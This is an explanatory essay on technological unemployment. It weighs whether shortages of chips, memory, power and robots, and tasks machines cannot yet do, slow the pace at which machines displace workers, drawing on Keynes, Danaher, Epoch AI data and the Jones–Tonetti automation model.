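# Bottlenecks to technological growth and the pace at which machines displace workers

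## The argument that machines will outpace human learning

Technological unemployment is joblessness caused by machines taking over work faster than people find other work. Economists have argued about it since the Industrial Revolution, and most have concluded that it is temporary. A more recent argument, the outpacing argument, is that it could last. On this view, machines improve exponentially while people take about as long as ever to learn a trade, so workers eventually fall behind and stay behind.

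A common objection is that growth runs into bottlenecks. A bottleneck is an input or step whose scarcity limits a whole process, however plentiful everything else becomes. Chips and electricity can be bottlenecks, and so can a task that only a person can do, or a firm that takes ten years to change how it works. How much a bottleneck helps workers depends on which part of the argument it affects and how it changes the pace of change. The rates at which technology improves, economic output grows, and people lose work can differ widely, though popular accounts tend to conflate them.

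### From Keynes to the chessboard

The British economist John Maynard Keynes (1930), in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, told his readers that they would soon hear a great deal about technological unemployment. He defined it as unemployment that comes from ways of saving labour "outrunning the pace at which we can find new uses for labour". By this definition, even slow invention can cause technological unemployment if people find new uses for labour more slowly still.

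Keynes thought technology was advancing quickly. Output per head in American factories had risen 40 per cent between 1919 and 1925, and he believed that within his own lifetime farming, mining and manufacturing might need only a quarter of the human effort they then took. He was optimistic that the resulting unemployment was "only a temporary phase of maladjustment". He expected living standards in the leading countries to rise four- to eightfold in a century, and suggested that people could share the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week.

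The argument that displacement will be lasting rather than temporary assumes that machines keep improving while people adjust. Brynjolfsson and McAfee (2012), two researchers at MIT, made this case in *Race Against The Machine* with an old story about the inventor of chess, who asks his emperor for one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third and so on. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had pointed out that after 32 squares the emperor owes about four billion grains, the yield of one large field, which he can supply. The whole board comes to 2⁶⁴ − 1 grains, a heap bigger than Mount Everest.

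Brynjolfsson and McAfee calculated that business computing reached the second half of the chessboard in 2006. Their calculation appears in a book excerpt that the radio station WBUR published with *Can We Win The 'Race Against The Machine'?* (2012). They started from 1958, when American government statisticians first listed information technology as a category of business investment, and assumed a doubling every 18 months under Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. At that rate, 32 doublings take 48 years.

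The date depends on the assumed doubling time. At 24 months, the same count ends in 2022, and at the 12 months that Gordon Moore reported in 1965, it ends in 1990. An exponential curve also grows by the same proportion on every square, so nothing changes at the thirty-third. The story is still right that a quantity can double for decades without reaching the level at which it matters, and then pass that level within a few years. For a worker, that level is the point at which a machine does the job well enough.

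Brynjolfsson and McAfee's strongest example was driving. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane had cited driving in traffic as a task that computers could not easily take over. In that year's contest for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert, the best entrant covered less than eight miles of a 150-mile course. Six years later Google announced that its cars had driven more than 1,000 miles on American roads with no human involvement. Brynjolfsson and McAfee concluded that each further doubling of computing power would widen the range of work that computers can affect, and that skills and institutions would have to work "harder and harder to keep up". They did not think the race was lost, and called themselves optimists about technology. They expected the computer revolution to take decades to play out.

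### The economists' reply, and what it leaves out

The legal scholar John Danaher turned this material into an explicit argument in *Are we heading for technological unemployment?* (2014). He began with the reply most economists would give, which has a theoretical part and a historical part.

According to the theory, firms install a machine because it does the work more cheaply. Lower costs reduce prices and increase sales, and the extra sales create work for people, either alongside the machines or in new lines of business. How much work returns to the same industry depends on how strongly buyers respond to price. Suppose a machine lets each worker make twice as much and the price halves. If buyers then want twice as much, the industry keeps all its workers. If they want hardly any more, nearly half the workers must find work elsewhere. Danaher, following Brynjolfsson and McAfee, gives artificial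 lighting as an example of the second case, because people need only so much of it. Economists answer that the amount of work in other industries keeps growing. They call the belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work the "lump of labour" fallacy. Danaher (2017), in *Building a Postwork Utopia*, gives the social media consultant as an example of a job that nobody could have held before the technology existed.

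The historical half is simply that 200 years of mechanisation have not produced lasting mass unemployment.

Danaher objects that the theory explains why new work should appear but assumes that people can learn to do that work before machines can. He calls this the outpacing problem. A parent might encourage a child to train as a software engineer, he writes, but by the time the child has the skills, machines might be better software engineers than most people. For the outcome to count, he says, unemployment would have to reach 70, 80 or 90 per cent and persist across generations. He claims only that the argument is plausible.

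It can be written as four premises.

1. Technology improves exponentially.
2. That improvement soon becomes machines doing people's tasks.
3. People retrain at a bounded speed.
4. No other work absorbs them in time.

If all four hold, and continue to hold, lasting unemployment follows. Suppose machines take the jobs of 2 per cent of the workforce every year, and each person needs four years to move into new work. About 8 per cent of the workforce is then between jobs at any time. At 5 per cent a year, the figure is 20 per cent. But a single wave of losses, even a large one, causes unemployment for only four years, which is Keynes's temporary phase. Unemployment lasts only if the losses keep coming or the new work runs out.

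Bottlenecks count against the first two premises. If chips or electricity run short, or if each advance in research takes more effort than the one before, technology may not keep improving exponentially, as premise 1 assumes. Premise 2 is weakened when a machine can do a task but doesn't displace the people who do it. Google's cars could drive themselves in 2010, but the company kept a person behind the wheel at all times to comply with driving laws, and no driver had lost a job to them. Often a machine takes over one part of a job while the rest still needs a person, or firms and customers are slow to adopt what already works. Tasks that production cannot do without, sometimes called weak links, also bear on premise 4, because people can move into them.

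Brynjolfsson and McAfee partly concede the point about premise 2. They write that computers need parallel innovation in business models, organisation, institutions and skills before they deliver their benefits. They argue that workers fall behind because institutions change slowly, but that slowness also holds back the machines, and it is not obvious which effect is larger.

None of this affects Premise 3 or some of Danaher's other worries. He also argues that a firm can now serve a world market with very few employees, and that androids able to do everything more cheaply than people would leave people with nothing to sell. Neither worry is about the pace of change. A bottleneck might postpone such a world, but people might still have no work once it arrived.

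### Slower, later or capped

The claim that bottlenecks will slow technological growth can mean at least three things, which have very different consequences for someone who is retraining. A bottleneck can lower the growth rate, so that every doubling from now on takes longer. It can delay growth once, as when a shortage halts progress for two years before the old pace resumes. Or it can cap growth, so that improvement stops permanently at some level.

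If capability doubles every D years, it grows by a factor of 2^(R/D) over R years. Here R is four years, a plausible length of time for learning a new profession from scratch.

| Doubling time | Growth during four years of retraining | Years to grow 256-fold | The same, after a two-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 256-fold | 4 | 6 |
| 12 months | 16-fold | 8 | 10 |
| 24 months | 4-fold | 16 | 18 |

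A lower growth rate helps the worker a great deal. If someone chooses a profession based on what machines can do today, machine capability will have grown 256-fold by graduation in the first row and 4-fold in the last. This increase depends only on the ratio of R to D, so with a doubling time of six months, cutting retraining from four years to one would help as much as lengthening the doubling time to 24 months.

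The two-year delay pushes back every date in the last column but doesn't change the second column, so anyone who starts a four-year course after the delay faces the same multiple as before. People whose training overlaps with the delay get some relief. If it covers half their course, the 256-fold growth in the first row shrinks to 16-fold. This helps only that cohort, and only if they know about the delay and use it.

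If there is a cap on how capable machines can become, its effect on workers depends on where it lies. People keep the jobs that require more ability than the cap allows. They may still lose jobs that require less, but they can then choose their next job knowing what machines will be able to do. A cap above the level required by nearly every human job would not help workers.

These multiples measure how outdated a worker's information becomes during training. A 256-fold rise in capability does not imply any particular number of job losses. In an example from the WBUR excerpt, the computer scientist Martin Grötschel found that the speed at which computers solved a standard optimisation problem rose 43 million-fold between 1988 and 2003, a factor of 1,000 from faster processors and 43,000 from better algorithms. Employment among people who plan schedules and routes could not have changed by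 anything like that factor. Once a machine does a task well enough and cheaply enough, making it a thousand times better displaces nobody further from that task. Estimating job losses from the multiples requires knowing how human tasks are spread along the scale of capability, which cannot be derived from a doubling time.

The American factories that impressed Keynes raised output per head at a rate equal to about 25 per cent over four years. Computing power that doubles every 18 months grows a little over sixfold in the same period. Because output and computing power are different quantities, comparing these figures does not show that workers now face a problem 25 times worse.

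### Two centuries of false alarms

Autor and Salomons (2017) opened *Does Productivity Growth Threaten Employment?*, a talk to central bankers, with a list of scares about machines replacing workers. It included the Luddites, an American labour secretary in 1927, a presidential commission in 1964, and the economist Wassily Leontief, who predicted in 1982 that the role of workers would diminish as that of horses had, and it ended with "Right now!" Kenneth Rogoff made the same case in his Project Syndicate column *King Ludd is Still Dead*, arguing that two centuries of innovation had brought no sharply rising trend in unemployment, though he allowed for long and painful adjustments.

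This is a strong record, and the reasons for it matter more than its length. In *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015) explain that the machines of the early nineteenth century could replace only a limited number of human activities. Those machines raised demand for other activities, such as repairing machines, supervising factories and keeping accounts, and new industries also grew up. Premise 2 above therefore held for a narrow range of tasks, and premise 4 failed.

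The same history is less reassuring about premise 3. Factories wiped out the handloom weavers quite rapidly after 1815. According to Mokyr and colleagues, the weavers' children, rather than the weavers themselves, could become engineers and telegraph operators, and the transition was largely "a one-generation affair". By one estimate they cite, British wages in the mid-1850s were less than 30 per cent above their level in the 1780s. By many estimates, pay took longer than a working lifetime to catch up with productivity. During the Depression, the labour economist Ewan Clague expected workers to be displaced faster than they were reabsorbed until age and death removed the surplus of older workers. If economies have adjusted in good part through a new generation replacing the old, they need decades to adjust.

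Some of the adjustment took the form of shorter working hours, which unemployment figures don't capture. Annual hours per employee in the industrialised West fell by about half between 1870 and 1998, from roughly 2,950 to 1,500. Keynes correctly predicted that hours would fall, but he was wrong about the fifteen-hour week.

Economists recognized early that their reassurances about machines were weakest when change was fast. Sir James Steuart wrote in 1767 that machines would cause unemployment only if they were introduced very suddenly, and that even then it would be temporary. Skidelsky (2018), in *Racing the Machine*, argues that the past is a poor guide because change was slower then, which gave new jobs time to replace those lost. *Will Automation Lead To Economic Crisis?* (2019), an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, puts existing automation in rich countries at the equivalent of 49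 robots for every person, with employment about where it has always been. But that automation arrived over decades, centuries and millennia. The essay suggests that retraining might not keep pace if a significant fraction of jobs disappeared within years, though it found no sign of this happening at the time.

Others went further and denied that anything was speeding up. In *Two myths about automation*, Eichengreen (2017) noted that total factor productivity, the part of output growth not explained by additional labour and capital, had stagnated across the advanced economies since 2005. The World Economic Forum's reprint, *Two myths about automation, debunked*, includes a second measure, which Eichengreen took from the economist Timothy Taylor. It counts the jobs added in growing occupations and lost in shrinking ones, and by that measure occupational change had been slowing since the 1980s.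 *Don't Fear the Robots* (2018) added that American firms were investing much less than one would expect just before an upheaval.

By 2010 American spending on equipment and software was back to 95 per cent of its peak while hiring stayed depressed, which Brynjolfsson and McAfee took as a sign that technology was leaving people behind. Mokyr and colleagues were doubtful, since weak demand after a deep recession may be a more plausible explanation. Eichengreen had the better evidence on whether machines were already displacing people at an accelerating pace in the 2010s. His second measure is especially persuasive because it tracks the movement of jobs directly instead of inferring it from output.

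The evidence is much weaker as a forecast. Danaher anticipated this weakness in what he calls the historical data problem, which is that past stability may come from the early, flat-looking stretch of an exponential curve. For example, an activity that makes up a thousandth of an economy and doubles every year while everything else stands still would add 0.1 per cent to total output in the first year and less than 1 per cent over the first three. In the eighth year alone it would add more than a tenth. A statistician who looked only at the first three years would correctly report stagnation. But the early record of a technology that never becomes important looks the same, so flat statistics are no evidence for the outpacing argument either. Telling the two cases apart takes some knowledge of what could stop the doubling, or stop it from affecting people's jobs.

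## Chips, memory, electricity and construction as limits on computing power

AI has improved exponentially, partly because the computing power behind it has grown exponentially. That computing power depends on chip factories, data centers and power stations that take years to build, and in 2026 AI companies could not buy as much of it as they wanted. How much the shortage helps people who are retraining depends on how much it slowed AI's progress, and for how long.

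### What an hour of machine work requires

When an AI model drafts a contract or fixes a program, it produces text in small pieces called tokens. For every token, the chips must fetch the model's stored numbers from memory and do arithmetic with them. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, uses the example of Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion of these numbers, which take up 500 gigabytes. A rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips can in theory fetch them all in just under a thousandth of a second. One fetch can serve hundreds of users at once, which keeps the cost down. But memory speed usually limits how fast the model writes, and much of the arithmetic hardware would sit idle if operators did not find other work for it.

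An hour of machine work takes memory as well as processors, and each has a long supply chain. Firms such as Nvidia and Google design AI chips but mostly do not make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes the logic dies, the parts that calculate, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron supply high-bandwidth memory, which stacks memory chips to move data unusually fast. TSMC then joins the logic and memory through advanced packaging. The finished chips go into a data center, which needs land, cooling and a connection to enough electricity, and all of this needs funding before customers start paying. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) explains that production can grow only as fast as the slowest step.

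Making a chip is fairly quick, but building the factories takes much longer. Epoch AI estimates that the finished product ships about 16 weeks after the logic die leaves the production line and about 8 weeks after packaging. The table draws on these estimates and on *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from CNAS, a Washington think tank.

| Input | Supply | Time to add more | In 2026 |
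|---|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced chips | 2–4 years for a factory, sometimes longer | Binding |
| High-bandwidth memory | Three main makers; a market of $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025 | Several years for a factory | Binding |
| Advanced packaging | About 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, about 70,000 at the end of 2025 | Capacity more than doubled in 2024 and nearly doubled in 2025 | Tight but easing |
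| Data centers and power | Tens of gigawatts in late 2025 | About 2 years for a gigawatt site | Binding for some companies |
| Money | Close to $1 trillion a year | Depends on investors | Strained, not yet binding |

### How chips replaced electricity as the tightest limit

In 2024 and 2025 the most common complaint was a shortage of power. The investor Tunguz quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warning in October 2025 that the company might have chips in inventory that it could not plug in. By early 2026, according to CNAS, OpenAI's executives were saying that their main constraint had moved from power to chips, and the head of TSMC agreed. TSMC's 3-nanometre production lines, which make the newest AI chips, went from about 70 per cent of capacity in early 2025 to 100 per cent or more by the end of that year, partly because TSMC was putting off maintenance. Customers have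 booked its 2-nanometre capacity through 2028, as well as all the capacity of a planned fourth factory in Arizona on which construction had not begun.

Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips took over 90 per cent of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced logic dies. Logic can still limit the supply of AI chips, because the 12 per cent is an average over several generations of production process. The newest AI chips are all made on 3-nanometre lines, where phone makers are also large customers, and spare capacity on other lines does not relieve a shortage there.

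Chip and memory manufacturers could have built more capacity, but they had reason to be cautious. During the pandemic their customers placed double orders to be sure of getting enough, and when those orders disappeared the manufacturers had factories they didn't need. In memory, booms and busts have cut the number of significant producers from more than 20 in the 1990s to three. TSMC and the big memory makers spent less on new capacity in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, just as demand from AI rose sharply. Factories take two to four years to build, so the shortage of 2026 is largely a result of those decisions, and is closer to a delay than a cap. The same firms are now investing heavily, and TSMC's chief executive said in April 2026 that supply would catch up with demand in 2027.

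Memory may take longer. A gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory uses three to four times as much factory capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, so making more of it sharply reduces how much ordinary memory factories can produce. Some memory prices rose more than 600 per cent in 2025, according to CNAS. In December 2026 the market research firm IDC forecast that phone shipments would fall 14 per cent that year and another 12.6 per cent in 2027, when the average phone would cost $682, as Gangwar (2026) reports in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*. IDC expects the steepest fall among the cheapest phones, from 533 million shipped in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *14年来首次！2027年全球手机出货量跌破10亿部* (2026).

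IDC also estimates that multi-year contracts and firm AI orders together take up about half of the available memory capacity. AI has been growing partly by taking memory from phones and laptops, which can't go on for long. If AI already has half the memory, taking the other half would only double its supply, which is less than a year's growth at the recent pace. Further growth would then require new factories or better use of existing memory. IDC expects no relief until the second half of 2028, and *Think PC prices are bad now?* (Hunt, 2026) gives the same outlook for computers. TrendForce, a rival firm, is more hopeful about flash memory, which is used for storage. It expects supply and demand to start rebalancing in the second half of 2027, mainly because people are buying fewer phones and laptops, according to Telecompaper's *Smartphone slowdown expected to ease NAND Flash shortages from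 2H27*.

### Buildings, power and local consent

One AI chip at full load draws about 1,000 watts, as much as a running microwave oven. By late 2025, AI data centers had a total power capacity comparable to the peak demand of New York state. Leading chips do about 40 per cent more work per watt each year, but Epoch AI points out that their work per dollar grows at roughly the same rate. Each dollar spent on chips therefore adds about as much to electricity demand as before, and total power use rises with total spending.

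Construction has kept up fairly well despite complaints. A gigawatt data center takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, the 2022 Nvidia chip used as a common unit. Epoch AI calculates that the computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, faster than total chip sales have grown.

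Local opposition can also stop a data center from being built. On 3 November 2026 American voters faced 41 local ballot measures to restrict data centers, by CNBC's count, and voted against the data centers in nearly all of them. A refusal in one county mostly sends the developer to another, with some delay and expense. But Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts the American share of the computing power sold since 2022 at 72 per cent, so refusals would matter worldwide if they spread across the country.

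The shortages also affect one another. A company that expects to run short of electricity orders fewer chips, which gives chip makers less reason to build factories. This may explain some of the caution of 2023 and 2024. If so, a power shortage in one year helped cause a chip shortage two years later.

### From sixfold to 2.5-fold a year

Despite these shortages, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter kept growing. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that it had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023, so its doubling time rose from under five months to about nine. Over four years of worker retraining, it would grow about 39-fold at the newer rate and about 1,300-fold at the 2023 rate.

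Bottlenecks explain only part of that difference. Sales in 2023 followed the release of ChatGPT and grew from a low base, so there was no good reason to expect sixfold growth to last. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

The 2.5-fold yearly growth comes from both better chips and higher spending. According to Epoch AI, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 per cent more performance each year since 2023. The remaining growth implies that spending rises by about 70 per cent a year, the same rate that Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives for the capital spending of the big cloud companies. Chips might keep improving for some time, but spending cannot grow at that rate for long. It is already approaching $1 trillion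 a year, or almost 1 per cent of world output, and four more years at 70 per cent would take it past $8 trillion. If spending levelled off and chips kept improving at their current rate, the computing power sold per quarter would grow about fivefold in four years rather than 39-fold.

Financing shows signs of strain. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter, after which they would have to borrow, sell shares or run down their savings. Reuters reported in November that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, and that the Bank of England regarded AI borrowing as a growing risk to the financial system.

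Revenue is also rising fast. Anthropic's went from an annual rate of $9 billion to $30 billion in the first months of 2026. Its spending on computing rose to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If lenders lost confidence, new orders could stop far faster than any factory can open or close. Chips already installed would keep working, though, and would probably become cheaper to rent.

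### Why the leading labs cannot keep outgrowing the industry

The companies that build the most capable models have increased their computing power faster than the supply of chips has grown. OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts of data center capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Allowing for better chips, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year, while the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. OpenAI did this by taking a larger share of the world's chips, and Anthropic probably did too.

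At the end of 2025 the two companies together probably had 15 to 20 per cent of the AI computing power in operation. If they started from 20 per cent and quadrupled their computing power every year while the world total tripled, they would have about 40 per cent after two and a half years and about 80 per cent after five. After that they could grow only about as fast as the industry. For them to keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year from a base of perhaps $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks that is feasible only if AI has begun to accelerate economic growth dramatically. It doesn't predict that progress would otherwise stop, since a constant budget still adds chips every year and researchers can do more with the ones they have.

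The number of chips one company can gather affects what machines can learn to do more than how many jobs they can do at once, because the largest training runs depend on it. The computing power used in those runs has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The number of hours of machine work available depends on the world's total supply of chips, whoever owns them.

### The long slowdown in processors

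The rapid doubling behind Brynjolfsson and McAfee's chessboard faded some time ago for ordinary processors. *Discussion* (Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian, 2025), a comment on a paper by the economist Pascual Restrepo, reproduces the yearly gains on a standard speed test. Processors improved by 52 per cent a year from 1994 to 2003, then by 23 per cent, then 12, and by only 4 per cent from 2015 to 2018. Over four years, the first rate makes a processor more than five times as fast, while the last makes it 17 per cent faster. Gains in performance per dollar fell in a similar way, from 48 per cent a year to 8 per cent by 2008–2013, although economists disagree about how to measure them.

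AI chips have so far escaped this. Their performance per dollar has recently risen by 49 per cent a year, about as fast as that of ordinary processors in the 1990s. They do many simple calculations at once, and designers have also made each calculation less precise. Halving the number of digits a chip works with roughly doubles its speed, and common formats have gone from 32 binary digits to 8 or 4. Epoch AI notes that there is little or no room to go lower. The recent rate also overstates the longer trend, because it includes one large jump to a new generation of chips. Since the early 2010s performance per dollar has doubled about every two and a half years, or about 32 per cent a year.

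Thompson and colleagues expect AI chips to meet the same physical limits as other processors, because the features on a chip are approaching the size of atoms. Their data series ends in 2018 and excludes AI chips, so it can't show when AI chip improvement might slow. It does show that regular doubling which had lasted for decades could fade within about fifteen years. If AI chip improvement slowed in the same way while spending levelled off, both sources of growth in computing power would weaken at the same time.

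### More work from the same chips

The best reply to these arguments is that better algorithms let a company train an equally good model with less computing power. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic progress in language models between 2014 and 2023 was worth a 22,000-fold increase in computing power, while more efficient hardware contributed a 45-fold increase. These gains average about threefold a year from algorithms and 1.5-fold a year from hardware.

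The cost of running a finished model has fallen even faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) compares GPT-3.5, a model from late 2022 that cost $20 per million tokens, with a later model that did better on a broad knowledge test for about $0.04, a 500-fold drop in less than three years. Epoch AI finds declines of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* multiplies a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency by 2.5-fold yearly growth in the chips available for running models. On these figures, the number of AI workers of a given ability could grow 25-fold a year. Over four years, that comes to about 390,000-fold, compared with 39-fold from growth in chips alone.

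Rental prices suggest that chip shortages still matter for jobs despite these efficiency gains. A chip normally gets cheaper to rent as it ages, but CNAS reports that an H100 cost more to rent in 2026 than it had several years earlier. The efficiency gains apply to a fixed level of ability, while customers have moved on to better models and set them to longer tasks. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens has been growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them from a model of fixed size has been growing about 3.4-fold, though its demand figures are rough.

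New hardware can help more than its arithmetic speed suggests. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, had grown 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while computing power had grown 2.6-fold. Agents work with a great deal of text at once, so they depend heavily on fast memory and fast links between chips, which newer hardware provides. If agent capacity kept growing at that rate for four years, it would increase about 450-fold. This figure is a better guide to how much work agents can do than either the 2.5-fold or the 25-fold figure.

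Existing chips are fairly plentiful for helping people with office work, but scarce for agents that work all day. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's newest chips, about 40 per cent of the world's supply at the end of 2025, could produce some 6 billion tokens a second from a model like Kimi K2.6 when handling requests of medium length. If they ran day and night, that would be enough for about 500 million people to use AI as heavily as the average Meta employee, but for only about 20 million to use it up to the daily limit that Apple reportedly sets for some of its engineers.

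High prices also bring in more supply, though faster for some inputs than for others. Packaging was the tightest limit in 2023, and TSMC then expanded its packaging capacity nearly fivefold in two years. Broadcom, which designs AI chips with Google, doubled the computing power it shipped in a single quarter of 2026, during the shortage. Neither packaging in 2023 nor electricity in 2025 stopped the growth, and total computing power kept growing about 2.5-fold a year while the tightest limit moved from one input to the next. The industry got past each of these limits by spending more, so this record is good evidence that the memory shortage will pass, but much weaker evidence that the industry could get past a limit on spending itself.

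*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the largest training runs can grow about 10,000-fold before power and other limits constrain them, probably within a decade. Algorithms also have limits, but these may be distant, since language models need, by the paper's rough estimate, about 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a human brain does.

### Robots for manual work

To do manual work, a machine needs a body as well as computing power. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade association, counted about 542,000 industrial robots installed in 2024 and about 4.7 million in use. Yearly installations had more than doubled in a decade, growing by a little over 9 per cent a year. Most of these robots are arms fixed in place in a factory, and they can do far fewer jobs than a robot that could walk onto a building site. Even if factories could switch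 to making general-purpose robots, starting at half a million a year and increasing output by 9 per cent a year, they would need about 34 years to make 100 million.

Robot production could certainly grow faster if such robots worked and sold well. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI able to do the work of human researchers would probably lead to explosive industrial growth. Chip packaging gives some idea of what is possible. With eager customers, ample money and an experienced manufacturer, it slightly more than doubled each year for two years. If robot production doubled every year from half a million, cumulative production would pass 100 million in the eighth year and a billion in the eleventh. This is nearer to an upper bound than a forecast, because robot makers would have to sustain for a decade a pace that chip packaging kept up for two years.

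The supply of robot parts would have to grow as fast as robot production. A mobile robot needs dozens of motors and gears, a battery, sensors and a computer that uses the same scarce memory as phones. Many of the motors contain magnets made with rare-earth metals, which Thompson and colleagues name as an input that could limit growth even in an economy where machines do all the work. Production of general-purpose robots would also start well below half a million a year. Even if production doubled every year, each tenfold reduction in the starting number would add more than three years to the time needed to reach a given output.

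Manual workers would therefore get more warning than office workers. A company can start using a new model within days on chips it already has, but a new robot exists only as a few prototypes until factories are built to make more.

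## Tasks that machines cannot yet do as limits on output

A firm still needs people for the tasks that machines cannot do, and those people limit its output no matter how many chips and robots it can buy. Such tasks are weak links in production. Economists tend to expect modest growth from AI over the next few decades, while people in the AI industry tend to expect a great deal. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of that disagreement to weak links.

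### O-rings and string quartets

The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 after a launch in record cold, because rubber seals called O-rings had turned brittle and leaked. Partly with the accident in mind, the economist Michael Kremer developed an "O-ring theory" of economic development (1993), in which a product is worth little unless every step goes right. Suppose a product takes ten steps, and workers do nine perfectly but botch the tenth half the time. Half the output is worthless, and further investment in the other nine steps won't reduce that share.

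In the 1960s, William Baumol described a related problem, now called Baumol's cost disease. A string quartet takes four players as long to perform today as it did in Beethoven's time, while a factory worker now produces many times more in an hour. Musicians' pay still has to rise roughly in line with factory pay, or they would leave for the factories, so concerts keep getting more expensive relative to goods. If people keep wanting concerts, a growing share of their spending goes to services whose productivity grows slowly, and the growth of the whole economy drifts towards that slower pace.

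In a simple example, a hundred people make a product in two steps, and at first each person can do one unit of either step in a day. Machines then double a worker's daily output in the first step every decade, while the second step never improves.

| Decade | People on the improving step | People on the unchanged step | Units a day | Growth over the decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 50 | 50 | |
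| 1 | 33 | 67 | 67 | 33% |
| 2 | 20 | 80 | 80 | 20% |
| 3 | 11 | 89 | 89 | 11% |
| 4 | 6 | 94 | 94 | 6% |

The technology improves exponentially throughout, but output can never exceed 100 units a day. The first step, which the technology improves, loses nearly nine-tenths of its workers in 40 years. These workers avoid unemployment only because they can all do the second step.

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) applied this reasoning to AI, which it treated as the latest stage of automation that began more than 200 years ago. In its model, machines take over a growing share of tasks on a schedule fixed in advance. Growth is limited by whatever is hard to improve, though it can explode if machines take over every task in both production and research. The paper showed what could happen but did not measure how much automation had contributed to past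 growth.

### The model of Jones and Tonetti

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, tried to measure it. Charles Jones, one of the three authors of the earlier model, and Christopher Tonetti are economists at Stanford. They have revised the paper several times, and their version of 29 March 2026 sets out the method in full. Its production function, written here as a sum over tasks, is

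Y = Z × [ Σ αᵢ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ) ]^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output, Yᵢ is how much of task i gets done, αᵢ is the weight of that task, and Z covers other sources of productivity, such as better product quality. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set it at 0.3. When σ is below one, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so a task done in very large quantities adds almost nothing to the sum, and the scarce tasks determine the total.

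If two tasks have equal weight and the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is 0.3, doubling one while the other stays fixed raises output by 25 per cent. A tenfold increase raises output by 34 per cent and an infinite increase by 35 per cent, so almost all the benefit comes from the early improvements.

Within any one task, machines and people are perfect substitutes, and firms use whichever is cheaper. If ψk and ψl are the amounts of a task that one machine and one person can do, r is the rent of the machine and w is the wage, the task passes to capital when

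ψk / ψl ≥ r / w

Suppose a machine rents for $20 an hour and fills in 10 forms an hour, so each form costs $2. A clerk who earns $30 an hour and fills in 12 costs $2.50 a form, so the firm uses the machine even though the clerk is faster. At a wage of $24, the two would cost the same. A rise in wages can therefore lead a firm to switch a task from a worker to a machine even if the machine has not improved.

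A firm automates a task as soon as a machine can do it at the same cost as a worker, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. Productivity rises afterwards because the machine keeps improving, while the worker's performance would have stayed the same.

### What automation contributed to past growth

This reasoning gives a way to split up the growth of total factor productivity:

productivity growth = (people's improvement + other sources) + capital share × (machines' improvement − people's improvement)

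Jones and Tonetti find that productivity in American private business grew 1.2 per cent a year from 1950 to 2023. People's improvement and other sources together subtracted at least 0.1 percentage points a year from that growth. Capital received 35 per cent of income on average, and machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. In the five industries they also studied, the gap ranged from at least 3.2 points in farming to at least 9.5 in computers.

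The figure showing that people hardly improved in 73 years leaves out gains from longer schooling, which the official statistics count separately. Jones and Tonetti think a graduate today would probably not be much better than one in 1950 at inverting matrices or writing essays without a computer.

The national accounts do not record how many tasks machines have taken over, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate this. For each industry, the tool listed 100 or more essential tasks that existed in 1950 and still exist today, then estimated how far machines had taken over each one in various years. By these estimates, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023. Jones and Tonetti also had to assume that the tasks passing to machines take at least as much labour as the average task people still do. They defend this assumption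 with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard, such as long calculations, tend to be easy for machines, while tasks people find easy, such as walking and seeing, tend to be hard for machines.

Jones and Tonetti then imagined that no new tasks had been automated after 1950, while machines kept improving at the historical rate at the tasks they already did. In this scenario, the machines' share of income falls from 35 per cent in 1950 to almost nothing by 2023, instead of rising to 42 per cent. Their work becomes so cheap that nobody spends much on it, so further improvement hardly matters. At least 87 per cent of productivity growth after 1950 disappears. Productivity in 2023 is at most about 12 per cent above its 1950 level, whereas it was actually about 2.4 times that level. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that research would probably have gone in other directions without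 new automation.

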